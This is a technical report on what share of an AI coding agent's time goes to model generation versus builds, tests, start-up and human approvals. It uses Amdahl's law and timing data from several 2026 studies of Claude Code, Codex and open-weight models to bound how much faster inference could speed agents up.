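# How much of an AI agent's time is model generation, and how that limits speedup from faster inference

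## How an agent's time divides and why the division limits speedup

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task, such as repairing software or looking for security weaknesses, by alternating between a language model and other software. The model generates text, some of which is a command. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then generates again. These steps usually don't overlap, so a task's wall-clock time (the time from start to finish) is mostly the time spent generating text plus the time spent running commands. Faster inference, which means running the trained model faster, shortens only the generation time.

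Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, discussed the time agents spend waiting for tools in a conversation with Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, at the chipmaker's GTC conference on March 18, 2026 (NVIDIA, *GTC 2026 Recommended Sessions*, 2026). According to Computer Weekly (2026), Dean said that human developers rarely worry about how long a C compiler takes to start. (A compiler translates source code into a program a machine can run.) For an agent that works far faster than a person, the same start-up time becomes a serious delay. Dean added that coding tools were already changing for this reason and that business applications would have to follow.

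The remark raises the question of how much of an agent's time goes to generation, and how much sooner a task would finish if generation took no time. The answer matters for AI safety because some arguments that an AI system could not do a harmful task quickly rely on delays outside the model. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern accepts that such limits would hold back a human given extra time to think, but argues that an AI could avoid most of them and make good use of a speedup.

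### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that drops the last row whenever it exports a table. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request like this. Its harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working directory, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run something, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. By then, according to Bolin, a single request may have led to hundreds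 of tool calls.

The bug fix needs far fewer. The durations below are invented, to have something to calculate with:

| Step | What happens | Generation (seconds) | Environment (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and read the export code | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Edit the code | 35 | 1 |
| 3 | Build the program | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | Run the tests; one fails | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | Read the failure and edit again | 45 | 1 |
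| 6 | Rebuild | 5 | 15 |
| 7 | Run the tests; all pass | 5 | 32 |
| 8 | Report to the user | 10 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **120** | **120** |

A step here is one model call together with the tool calls it produces. Generation time is the time the run spends waiting for the model to read its input and produce its output. Environment time is the rest of the wall-clock time. In this example it is all tool time, the interval between a tool call and its result, but in practice it also includes start-up, network delays, harness overhead, and waits for people. For instance, Codex can be set to ask the user's permission before it runs certain commands. The generation share, g, is generation time divided by wall-clock time. In the table it is 120 seconds out of 240, or 0.5.

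The steps come in this order because each one needs the previous one's output. The model cannot write a sensible edit until the export code is in its prompt. The compiler needs that edit before it can build the program, and the tests need the built program. The second edit depends on a failure message from the tests. A faster model would reach each of these waits sooner but would not shorten them.

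A harness can overlap some operations, for example by reading several files at once or running a slow build in the background while the model works on something else. An agent can also start a sub-agent, a second agent that it launches through a tool call to work on part of the task. For the first agent, the sub-agent's whole run is one long tool call, even though much of that time is spent waiting for a model. Dally expects chip design to work this way, with a master agent directing specialized sub-agents that negotiate with one another, Computer Weekly reported. When operations overlap, the sum of their durations is greater than the wall-clock time. The critical path, the chain of dependent operations that takes longest from end to end, determines the wall-clock time, and speeding up an operation off that path doesn't make the task finish sooner. In the bug fix, every operation is on the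 critical path, so the total time is the sum of the two columns.

### What the model does during generation time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the input tokens, and the hardware can work on many of them in parallel because they are all available from the start. In the second, decode, the model produces output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. When a company advertises a speed in tokens per second for a single user, it normally means decode speed.

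The time to first token is the delay between sending a request to a remote model and receiving the first output. It includes the trip across the network, any queue at the provider, and prefill. An agent incurs this delay at every step, so eight times in the bug fix. Steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 each produce little more than a one-line command, so most of their generation time could easily be prefill, and a chip that speeds up only decode would do little to shorten them.

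Prefill could grow very large in a long run, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows quadratically with the length of the conversation. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long by step 100, and a model that reprocessed the whole prompt at each step would have processed about five million tokens. Prompt caching avoids most of this work. The provider stores the computation from the previous request and reuses it for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the model processes only the new tokens, about 100,000 over the whole run.

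Caching works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the saving is easily lost. Codex at one point listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. To protect the cache, Codex now records a change of working directory by adding a message at the end of the prompt instead of editing the earlier one. The generation share, g, therefore depends on the provider and the harness as well as the model. The same model would have a higher g in a harness that caused more cache misses, because it would spend more time reprocessing the prompt.

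Bolin also writes that the cost of running the model generally dominates the cost of network traffic, so the Codex team concentrates on the model. That comparison doesn't cover builds and tests, which account for nearly all of the environment time in the bug fix.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic for this kind of limit comes from Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer architect at IBM, who argued against the view that single processors had reached their limits and that the way forward was to connect many of them. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", and this share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve it, but very probably could not cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput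 to between five and seven times the sequential rate. His figures can be reconstructed: half of 40% is 20%, which allows a speedup of 1/0.2 = 5, and a third of 40% is about 13%, which allows about 7.5.

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole task when part of it gets faster. In Saylor Academy's version, the speedup is 1/((1−p) + p/s), where p is the share of the task's running time that benefits from an improvement and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. The formula came after Amdahl's paper, which contains no equations, as a 2007 reprint's editors pointed out.

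To apply it to an agent, let T be the wall-clock time. Generation takes gT and the environment takes (1−g)T. If generation becomes k times faster, it takes gT/k, while the environment takes as long as before. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup of the task:

S = T / ((1−g)T + gT/k) = 1 / ((1−g) + g/k)

As k grows, the term g/k shrinks towards zero and S rises towards 1/(1−g), which it never exceeds. That limit is the speedup ceiling.

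In the bug fix, tenfold inference cuts generation from 120 seconds to 12. The task then takes 132 seconds instead of 240, a speedup of 1.8. With an infinitely fast model the 120 seconds of building and testing would remain, and the speedup would be exactly 2. Other shares give very different results:

| Generation share (g) | Speedup with 10× faster generation | Speedup with 100× faster generation | Ceiling, 1/(1−g) |
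|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If an agent spends half its time on generation, making generation ten times faster achieves most of the possible speedup, and a second tenfold improvement makes the agent only about 9% faster. If generation takes 95% of the time (g = 0.95), the second tenfold improvement still makes the agent 2.4 times faster.

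The ceiling is much more sensitive to g when g is high. If someone measures g as 0.95 and the true value is 0.90, the ceiling is 10, not 20. The same five-point error around g = 0.1 changes the ceiling by less than 0.1. A rough measurement is therefore enough to show that an agent has little to gain from faster inference, but showing that it has a lot to gain requires a careful measurement.

The formula also gives generation's share of the time from the speedup ceiling, since g = 1 − 1/ceiling. A claim that an infinitely fast model would at most double an agent's speed implies that generation takes 50% of the time, and a threefold ceiling implies 67%.

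The factor k has to describe all of generation, but advertised speeds usually describe decode alone, so it is easy to overestimate k. Suppose that prefill accounts for 24 of the 120 seconds of generation in the bug fix, and that a new chip makes decode ten times faster but doesn't change prefill. Generation then takes 24 + 9.6 = 33.6 seconds, so k is about 3.6, and the task speeds up by a factor of 1.6 instead of the 1.8 that k = 10 would give.

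### When generation becomes very fast

At the GTC session, Dally indicated how large k might become. He said that when engineers optimize inference for low delay, most of the remaining delay is communication between chips. Nvidia was experimenting with simpler routers that cut bandwidth from 400 to 200 gigabits per second to bring the delay in each router below 50 nanoseconds. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that with these he could see "relatively big models" running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. This is a forecast from a company that sells the hardware, and the article gives no date for it.

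Dally's numbers show why Dean would mention something as minor as compiler start-up. If the model writes 300 tokens in a step and the harness then spends half a second starting a compiler, decode at 100 tokens per second takes 3 seconds and start-up is 14% of the step, ignoring prefill and the compilation itself. At 10,000 tokens per second, decode takes 0.03 seconds and start-up is 94% of the step. Decode is a hundred times faster, but the whole step is only 6.6 times faster. Increasing decode speed to 20,000 tokens per second would raise the step's speedup to 6.8 times.

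The example also shows that g depends on the model and its speed. It fell from 0.86 to 0.06 after the change, with the same compiler and 300 tokens. A generation share measured on a slow system gives the ceiling on speedup relative to that system, so someone who already has a fast one has less to gain.

All these ceilings depend on two assumptions. The first is that the task stays the same. A team with a faster model might instead have the agent think longer about each edit, or compare five possible repairs before building one, and get better work in the same time. Justin Rattner of Intel made a similar point about parallel computers in a caption to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, writing that on larger problems the sequential part and the coordination overhead can become negligible.

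The other assumption is that the environment does not get faster. Amdahl did not expect bottlenecks to last forever, and he observed that engineers had overcome each successive obstacle in the design of sequential computers. Redesigning the tools, as Dean urges, could make the environment faster. If engineers halved the time that the bug fix spends on builds and tests, from 120 seconds to 60, an infinitely fast model would finish the task four times as fast as in the original run, instead of twice as fast.

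## How to time a run and classify each second

The durations in the bug fix were already sorted into two columns. A real run produces a log of timestamped events, and the analyst has to decide which seconds count as generation. A compiler run clearly doesn't, but other intervals could reasonably be classified either way. In one set of measurements, a single such choice changes the generation share, g, from under half to about 80%.

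### From timestamps to a generation share

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose when the task starts and ends. The start could be the user's request, the moment a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) begins to load, or the first model request. The end could be the agent's last message or the moment a grader finishes checking the work.
2. Record the time of every model request, its first and last output tokens, every tool call and every tool result.
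3. Assign each interval between those timestamps to a category: generation, tools, start-up, harness, or waiting for a person or a remote system. The categories should add up to the wall-clock time. Any unexplained remainder gets a line of its own.
4. Work backwards from the end of the task along the critical path, asking at each point which operation had to finish before the next could begin. Count only the seconds on that path.

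The harness is the easiest place to collect timestamps. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can export a timed record, called a span, for each model request and tool call. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tracing* describes similar logs in Inspect, its software for evaluating models. Researchers who cannot modify a harness can record the traffic with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the services it calls. To time ten agent applications for *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added timing code where they could change the source and used proxies elsewhere.

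Logs from separate components also have to line up, which is difficult when operations overlap, fail or run again. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches shared identifiers to a run's events and puts them all on one time base.

Everyday logs often lack the time of the first token. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code and Codex logs from 43 developers' computers. They measured generation from the last user message or tool result to the model's last output, so their measurement includes the time to first token. For Codex, they also estimated the time to first token separately, at 3.1 seconds per step. To do this, they calculated the time per visible token, used it to estimate how long the hidden reasoning tokens took, and subtracted that from the time before the reasoning ended.

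### Start-up, queues and harness overhead

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on software tasks, each in a fresh container, using either Claude Haiku 4.5 over the network or GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. Preparing the container and launching the agent took 31–48% of the total time, mostly to remap file ownership in container images of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes. Generation took 40–45% of the total time. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 19.8% of the time for Haiku and 34.9% for GLM, leaving about 80% and 65% for generation.

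Start-up belongs in the total if every task begins with a new container, because the user has to wait for it. But a developer's agent usually works in an environment that is already running, and a company can prepare containers before anyone needs them. It is best to report g both with and without start-up. Zheng and colleagues left out the time to download the image, so even their longer total omits part of start-up.

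Time to first token is harder to classify because only the prefill part is strictly generation. A log on the user's computer records this time as a single delay, so the whole request usually has to count as generation.

The wait before the first token can be a large part of generation time. The median Codex output in the TraceLab logs was 184 tokens, which takes about 3 seconds at the median decode speed of 61 tokens per second. If the 3.1-second estimate for that wait is right, about half of a typical step's generation time passes before the first token. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that prefill took only 1.4–9.0% of model time. Their figure leaves out the network and any queue, because they read prefill and decode times from their own server and limited the number of simultaneous runs to keep the prompt cache intact. When Park and colleagues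 served 32 agent sessions from one GPU, 5% of requests queued for 7.9 seconds or longer.

How much of a request to count as model generation depends on the improvement being studied. It should be decode time alone for a chip that speeds up only decode, and the whole request for a service that also shortens its queues and prefill.

Failed requests need a separate category. When a provider rejects a request because of load, the harness pauses before retrying. Inspect's first pause is 3 seconds, but by the tenth request it is 25 minutes, according to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*. Counting that pause as generation would wrongly imply that a faster model could eliminate it.

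Inspect also calculates "working time", which is clock time minus certain waits. These include failed requests and the pauses after them, queues for shared resources, approvals, and questions to a person, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. UK AISI's older *Errors and Limits* lists only failed requests and queues for shared resources, so working times from different versions may not be comparable.

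The harness took up to 9% of the total time in Park and colleagues' experiments with three open-source harnesses. Engineers can reduce this overhead without changing the model or the tools, which is a good reason to count it separately, as Chang and colleagues do. Calculating generation time as the total minus tool time counts harness overhead as generation. Zheng and colleagues measure tool time from the model's request to the returned result, so their tool time includes part of the overhead.

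### What tool time contains

"Tool time" often includes time when no command is running. Zhu and colleagues could compare two durations for 253,391 Codex tool calls. The end-to-end time runs from the model's tool call to the recorded result, and the internal time is how long the command itself ran, as reported by the software that ran it. The calls took 418.1 hours end to end, and 77.8 of those hours (18.6%) were not part of the internal time.

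The median gap was 0.13 seconds, but the longest 1% lasted 10 seconds or more. The tool that launches shell commands, exec_command, accounted for 64.1 of the 77.8 hours, and these gaps made up about two-thirds of its end-to-end time. Zhu and colleagues suspect that permission prompts cause the long gaps, although starting the shell and scheduling the command also take time. The released logs don't record approvals, so they can't confirm this. For a larger release of the data, the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, reports a gap of 21.7% as an upper limit on the time spent waiting around a call. Faster builds and tests would not shorten these gaps, whatever their cause.

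For Codex, Zhu and colleagues use the reported execution time where they have it. The Claude Code logs in the same dataset don't record execution time separately, so tool time for Claude Code runs from call to result and includes any time in between when the tool wasn't executing. The two agents' tool times therefore measure somewhat different things.

Some tools mostly wait for a person. Claude Code uses ExitPlanMode to present a plan and wait for the user's approval, and AskUserQuestion to ask the user a question. On SyFI TraceLab, ExitPlanMode accounts for about 239 hours over 672 calls, an average of 21 minutes per call, and AskUserQuestion accounts for another 664 hours. Bash, which runs shell commands, accounts for about 1,247 hours over 159,000 calls. Nearly all of the roughly 900 hours in the first two tools must have been people reading, deciding, or doing something else. Zhu and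 colleagues count these waits as tool execution because their category for human thinking covers only the gap before a user's next message.

Time spent waiting for approval belongs in the total when measuring how long a user waits for a result, but not when estimating how fast an agent could work with permission prompts switched off. Claude Code's telemetry allows both calculations because it splits each tool span into the wait for permission and the execution. When the reviewer is another model, the wait is mostly generation, which faster inference could shorten. Inspect's working time excludes approval by a model as well as by a person, so it would not reflect that speedup.

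Sub-agents create the opposite problem, because their "tool" time includes generation. Claude Code starts them with a tool called Agent, which took about 80 hours over 2,546 calls on SyFI TraceLab, or nearly two minutes per call. Yuan and colleagues count a sub-agent's whole run as part of the parent's tool call. In their tests of Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, such calls averaged about 58 seconds on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that often require web research, they averaged 916 seconds with the model's reasoning mode on.

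That convention is convenient because the parent's log may contain only the call and its result, and it is correct if only the parent's model gets faster. Usually, though, the same improvement would speed up both agents, so the sub-agent's generation should be counted with the parent's. Claude Code's telemetry nests a sub-agent's model requests and tool calls under the tool span that started it, so an analyst can classify them the same way as the parent's. The correction can be small. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, sub-agents took 17.3% of Haiku's tool time, and tools took about a fifth of the time after start-up, so reclassifying all sub-agent time as generation would raise g by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

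A log can also include tool time in model time. When the open-source assistant OpenClaw runs Claude Code, it records each complete turn as a single "model call", according to OpenClaw's documentation. A reader who missed the label marking the record as a turn would count any tool calls in it as generation.

### Parallel calls and background commands

If the model requests a 20-second test and a 5-second search together, and the harness runs them in parallel, the next step can begin after 20 seconds. Adding up the tool calls gives 25. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which proposes a way to run tool calls ahead of time, writes the duration of an agent's loop as

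T = Σ (model time in step i + longest tool call in step i)

where the sum runs over all the steps. SyFI TraceLab's hours by tool simply add up the calls, and the site notes that they do not measure elapsed time.

Correcting for parallel tool calls makes a fairly small difference for most current agents. The TraceLab logs average 1.2 tool calls per step. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15–25% of tool calls in GAIA and SWE-bench (another set of software tasks) could run in parallel with the call before them.

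Background commands need more care because they overlap with generation. Suppose an agent starts a 100-second build in the background, spends 60 seconds writing documentation, and then waits 40 seconds for the build. The build is the critical path for all 100 seconds, so generation on the critical path is zero, and even an infinitely fast model would not finish sooner. Classifying each second by what the model was doing would wrongly give 60 seconds of generation and 40 of tool time.

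If the build took only 40 seconds, the 60 seconds of writing would be the critical path and g would be 100%. Even with an infinitely fast model, the build would still take 40 seconds, so 1/(1−g) would overstate the possible speedup. When operations overlap, an analyst should set generation time to zero and find the critical path again.

Codex moves long-running commands into the background, and the model then checks on them with a tool called write_stdin. This tool accounted for 314.6 of the 418.1 end-to-end hours in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Much of the time recorded under write_stdin is therefore likely to be builds, tests and other commands that exec_command had started. Each check also requires a short generation, often of about 40 tokens, while the command continues to run.

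Inspect's working time does not include background work done during a wait, such as a wait for approval. UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working-time limit.

### One run with four generation shares

Consider a 600-second run in which nothing overlaps. The durations are invented:

| Interval | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Container and agent start-up | 60 |
| Model requests, before the first token | 60 |
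| Model requests, decode | 180 |
| Tests | 170 |
| Sub-agent, decode | 40 |
| Sub-agent, its own file searches | 10 |
| Waiting for a person to approve a command | 30 |
| Harness | 20 |
| Waiting for a remote server, outside any tool call | 30 |
| **Total** | **600** |

The parent's log shows 240 seconds of model requests and 250 seconds of tool calls, because the tests, the sub-agent and the approval all look like tools. For simplicity, the sub-agent's time to first token is negligible. Here are four ways to calculate g:

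| What counts | Generation (seconds) | Total (seconds) | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's model requests | 240 | 600 | 40% |
| The sub-agent's generation as well | 280 | 600 | 47% |
| The same, with start-up excluded | 280 | 540 | 52% |
| Decode only, for both agents, with start-up included | 220 | 600 | 37% |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The naive 40% applies if only the parent's model gets faster. If the sub-agent's model gets faster too, 47% applies to a user who has to wait for the container to start, and 52% to one whose container is already running. The 37% applies to a chip that speeds up only decode.

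Two methods can also give similar figures by accident. Decode alone, with start-up excluded, takes 220 of 540 seconds, or 41%. That is very close to the naive count, even though the two methods count start-up, the sub-agent and the time to first token differently. The tool share depends just as much on the method. The naive count puts it at 42% of the run, but tests and file searches ran for only 180 seconds, or 30%.

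### What a published figure must disclose

Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can look limited by its model when the model is slow, by its tools when the container is slow, and by the network when its parts run far apart. A generation share therefore needs a description of the whole set-up as well as the definitions behind it. To be usable, a published figure should come with answers to these questions:

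- When did the clock start and stop, and did the total include downloading the image, starting the container and grading the result?
- Which model, harness and tools did the agent use, in which versions, and on what hardware or from which provider?
- How fast was decode, how many runs shared the server, and how often did the prompt cache work?
- Did the timestamps come from the harness, a proxy or the model server, and do they separate queueing, prefill and decode?
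- Where did failed requests, the pauses before retries and harness overhead go?
- Does tool time cover only the command's execution, or everything from call to result?
- Did a person or another model have to approve anything, and does the total include that wait?
- Did a sub-agent's generation count as generation or as tool time?
- Did the analyst add up parallel and background operations, or follow the critical path?
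- How many runs does the figure cover, and does it include runs that failed or hit a time limit?
- Is the figure a mean of each run's share, a median, or total generation time divided by total time? For Haiku, Zheng and colleagues' mean tool share after start-up was 19.8%, but the median was 11.6%. Dividing total by total gives long runs more weight, so it can produce a third answer.

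## Measured time on software tasks

Six studies from 2026 timed agents while they wrote and ran code. The share of time spent on model generation, g, ranged from 27% for an agent running scientific models to 98% for one answering questions about data. Faster inference could therefore speed up these agents by at most a factor of 1/(1−g), which ranges from about 1.4 to 50. On software tasks alone, g ranged from about 40% to more than 80%.

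### Daily work with Claude Code and Codex

Only Zhu and colleagues timed ordinary work. The June 2026 version of their paper covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, with about 357,000 model calls and 433,000 tool calls. The developers were building and evaluating computer systems for research, so they may have run more long experiments than most programmers.

Zhu and colleagues divide each session into requests, which run from a user's message to the agent's final answer and exclude the wait for the user's next message. Generation took 41.0% of the 2,783 hours of requests, and tools took 59.8%. These add up to 100.8% because generation and tools sometimes overlap, and because the time for each parallel tool call is counted in full. The project's website, TraceLab, gives 37.7% and 61.0% for a later set of logs with nearly twice as many model calls, so the split has changed little.

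The time in a typical request is divided very differently from the total time. The median generation time was 28.8 seconds and the median tool time was 0.3 seconds, so at least half of the requests spent almost no time waiting for tools. But the mean tool time was 2.5 minutes, about 500 times the median, because a few calls took very long.

Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls and 85% of tool time. In Claude Code, they were 4.9% of calls and 92% of tool time, while the 70% of calls that finished within a second took less than 1% of the time. In Codex, calls longer than a minute were 3.1% of calls and 61% of tool time. The actual difference between the agents may be smaller, because Codex checks repeatedly on background commands, so a ten-minute build can appear in its logs as many short calls.

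Some of the long calls were waiting for the user rather than running commands, and excluding them would raise g. Shell commands took 57% of the tool time that TraceLab lists for the later logs (1,748 of 3,089 hours).

It is harder to tell which commands took so long, because the website times a program only if no other program ran in the same call. That was true of 15% of Claude Code's shell calls and 71% of Codex's. In those calls, programs that search or print text usually finished within tens of milliseconds. Python scripts, Docker (which runs containers) and pytest (which runs Python tests) typically took seconds, and sometimes tens of seconds.

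### Benchmark tasks

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on real issues from software projects, taken from the SWE-rebench collection. It attempted 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, all on one 24-core machine. Runs averaged 10.8 minutes with GLM and 5.8 minutes with Haiku. Running tools took 13–24% of the total time, less than either start-up or generation.

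Shell commands took 81% of Haiku's tool time and nearly all of GLM's. Tests took the largest share of that command time, 73% for Haiku and 45% for GLM, and installing packages took about 10% for both. Multiplying these shares suggests that tests took roughly 12% of Haiku's time after start-up and 15% of GLM's. Even if tests had taken no time, each agent would have been less than 1.2 times as fast.

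Yuan and colleagues found that generation took 71–98% of the time, much more than the 40–45% Zheng and colleagues found. They ran Claude Code with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on a server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs. The range covers 20 combinations, since they tested each model with reasoning on and off on five benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that consist mainly of software work, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of command-line tasks), tools took at most 17.7% and 17.6% of the time, so g was at least 82% on both. The model's share was highest on DABstep, a set of data-analysis questions, at 96–98%, and lowest on GAIA, where agents often had to wait for web pages.

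Long calls also raised the average on SWE-bench Pro. With reasoning on, Gemma's shell commands averaged 15.8 seconds, although three-quarters of them took 4.3 seconds or less.

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that called Gemini 3 Flash over the network and ran its tools in containers on a 24-core cloud machine. The three coding benchmarks were SWE-bench, BigCodeBench (writing Python functions that use existing libraries) and APPS (programming puzzles). With one task running at a time, local commands took 39% of the time on average across the three benchmarks, and requests to the model, including network delays, took the other 61% or so. The tasks were short, averaging between 21.5 and 95.4 seconds depending on the benchmark.

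Park and colleagues compared the harnesses OpenHands, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw on 20 tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and DeepResearch Bench (a set of research assignments). They ran each task five times, using Qwen3.6-35B on one H100. Tools took 13–48% of the time and the harness took up to 9%, which leaves between about 43% and 87% for the model. The tool share was highest for Hermes Agent on Terminal-Bench 2. They also had logs from a commercial platform, but those logs lacked timings for individual steps, which were too sensitive to collect.

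### Agents that run scientific models

Tools took the most time in a study of scientific work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task, the agent could use a published specialist model, but it had to find the model and write its own code to run it. One task also required training the specialist model further. The agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes and one GPU.

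Wiedmann and colleagues timed 13,440 runs with five language models. The median share of time spent on tools was between 54% and 73%, depending on the language model. Much of this time was spent running neural networks, but speeding up only the agent's language model would not shorten it.

The table shows the results of all six studies.

| Study | Work | What the timing covers | Generation | Tools | Other |
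|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | Daily use of Claude Code and Codex | User's message to final answer; tools include sub-agents and questions to the user | 41.0% | 59.8% | |
| Zheng and colleagues | SWE-rebench with Claude Code | Container start-up to the end of the task, without the image download | 40–45% | 13–24% | Start-up, 31–48% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks with Claude Code | Model and tool time; tools include sub-agents | 71–98% | 2–29% | |
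| Choi and colleagues | Three coding benchmarks | Requests to a remote model, and local commands | About 61% | 39% | |
| Park and colleagues | Three benchmarks, one of them not software | Whole run, with the harness separate | About 43–87% | 13–48% | Harness, up to 9% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Four scientific tasks | Time before each model response and each tool result | 27–46% | 54–73% | |

### Model speed

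The results for the Qwen models in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments fit the expectation that slower inference raises g. Generation took 45% of the time with the largest model, which produced 70 tokens per second, and 30% with the smallest, which produced 127. At 127 tokens per second, with nothing else changed, the largest model's share would have fallen from 45% to 31%. Speed could therefore account for nearly all of the difference, though this doesn't prove that it did, because the smallest model also worked in shorter steps.

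Claude Sonnet 5 spent 27% of its time generating, compared with 41% for the mid-sized Qwen model, even though their speeds were almost the same at 84 and 83 tokens per second. Both models generated for between 4 and 5 seconds per step, but a step took about 17 seconds for Sonnet and 10 for Qwen, so Sonnet's tools ran for roughly 12 seconds per step and Qwen's for 6. Sonnet may have put more work into each command, since it made fewer than half as many tool calls per run as the largest Qwen model.

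Model speed might also explain why the results of two studies of Terminal-Bench 2 differ. Tools took at most 17.6% of the time in Yuan and colleagues' tests but up to 48% in Park and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues' server produced about 30 tokens per second for each request to Qwen3.6-27B. Park and colleagues' model is larger, but it should run much faster because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The previous version, with the same number of parameters, reached 127 tokens per second on one H100 in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments. Making generation four times as fast in Yuan and colleagues' tests would have raised the tool share from 17.6% to about 46%.

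That is close to 48%, but Park and colleagues also used different harnesses and only 20 of the tasks. They chose those tasks so that OpenClaw would solve about half of those it attempted. Their results can't show how much of the difference came from speed and how much from the harness or the choice of tasks.

Generation speed seems to explain only a small part of the gap between daily use and benchmarks. In Zhu and colleagues' daily logs, the median speed, including the wait for the first token, was 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex. Yuan and colleagues' model ran at 30 tokens per second. If it had run at 47, g on SWE-bench Pro would have fallen from 82% to about 75%, still far above the 41% in the daily logs.

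### Reasoning length

Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen and Gemma with reasoning switched on and off. The two highest tool shares they report, 28.7% for Gemma and 24.9% for Qwen, both came from GAIA runs with reasoning on, even though reasoning at length before each command should raise g by adding generation time. When switched on, reasoning made up 29–41% of Qwen's output tokens and 46–68% of Gemma's.

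One reason is that reasoning also changed what the tools did. Gemma's web fetches on GAIA averaged 30 seconds with reasoning on and 4 seconds with it off. Its sub-agents averaged 322 seconds and 32 seconds respectively, although the 32-second average comes from only six calls. Since a sub-agent's generation counts as tool time here, longer reasoning can raise tools' share of the time. Reasoning can also change the number of steps.

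Reasoning probably doesn't explain the low g in daily use either. It made up 41% of Codex's output tokens in Zhu and colleagues' logs, at the top of the range for Qwen. Claude Code doesn't log reasoning tokens separately, so the same comparison isn't possible for Claude. Wiedmann and colleagues also switched reasoning off in some runs, but they report only combined timings for each model.

### Test suites and the machines that run them

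Test suites explain much of the variation between tasks in the same study. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, tools took from 0% to 86% of the time after start-up on individual tasks, and tests were the largest part of command time. Choi and colleagues found that peak processor use varied much more between SWE-bench tasks, which each involve a different project's tests, than between APPS tasks, which usually run one or two small programs.

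It is less clear how much tests contribute to the differences between studies, because most studies don't time them separately. Chance also affects the timings. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times with the same set-up. The agent wrote a different solution each time, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. With only 20 tasks per benchmark, a few unusual runs could shift the average noticeably.

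The machine that runs the tests can matter as much as the tests themselves. Choi and colleagues showed this by recording the model's outputs and response times once, then replaying them while the tools ran for real. This kept the agent's commands the same every time and let the researchers change the model's speed and the tools' hardware independently. New SWE-bench tasks arrived every two seconds on average, and all of them shared the same processor cores.

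With eight cores, tripling the model's response times made tasks take 2.59 times as long. If the tools took equally long in both cases, the generation share at the original speed follows from

(1−g) + 3g = 2.59

which gives g ≈ 0.80. With two cores and the original response times, tasks took 1.88 times as long as with eight. The model's time was the same, so its share must have fallen to about 0.80/1.88, or 42%. Taking away six cores roughly halved g without changing anything the model wrote.

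A heavier load had a similar effect. When Choi and colleagues raised the rate from one task every two seconds to six per second, SWE-bench tasks took 2.4 times as long, BigCodeBench tasks took 6.4 times as long, and APPS tasks took no longer. The delay on BigCodeBench came mainly from writing to disk. Because the replay kept the model's response times fixed, g fell by the same factors. A company that runs many agents on one busy machine could therefore measure a much lower g than a researcher who runs them one at a time.

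The replay also showed that the model's speed can affect how long the tools take. With two cores, tripling the model's response times cut the share of scheduling periods in which the tools hit their processor limit from 78% to 41%, because fewer tasks were running commands at the same moment. On a busy machine, a faster model's commands would arrive closer together and compete for the same cores, so tool time would increase.

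### Start-up and very long commands

Start-up time accounts for most of the difference between Zheng and colleagues' results and Yuan and colleagues'. Excluding start-up, generation takes about 80% of Haiku's time, close to the 82% minimum that Yuan and colleagues found on software benchmarks. For GLM it is still lower, at 65%. The reason is uncertain because GLM differed from Haiku both in how it worked and in where it ran.

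The generation share is a similar 41% in Zhu and colleagues' logs of daily use, but there it is low because of long tool calls. Start-up can't explain it, because those requests usually began in an environment that was already running. Without calls longer than a minute, tool time would fall by 85% and g would rise from 41% to about 82%, level with Yuan and colleagues' software benchmarks.

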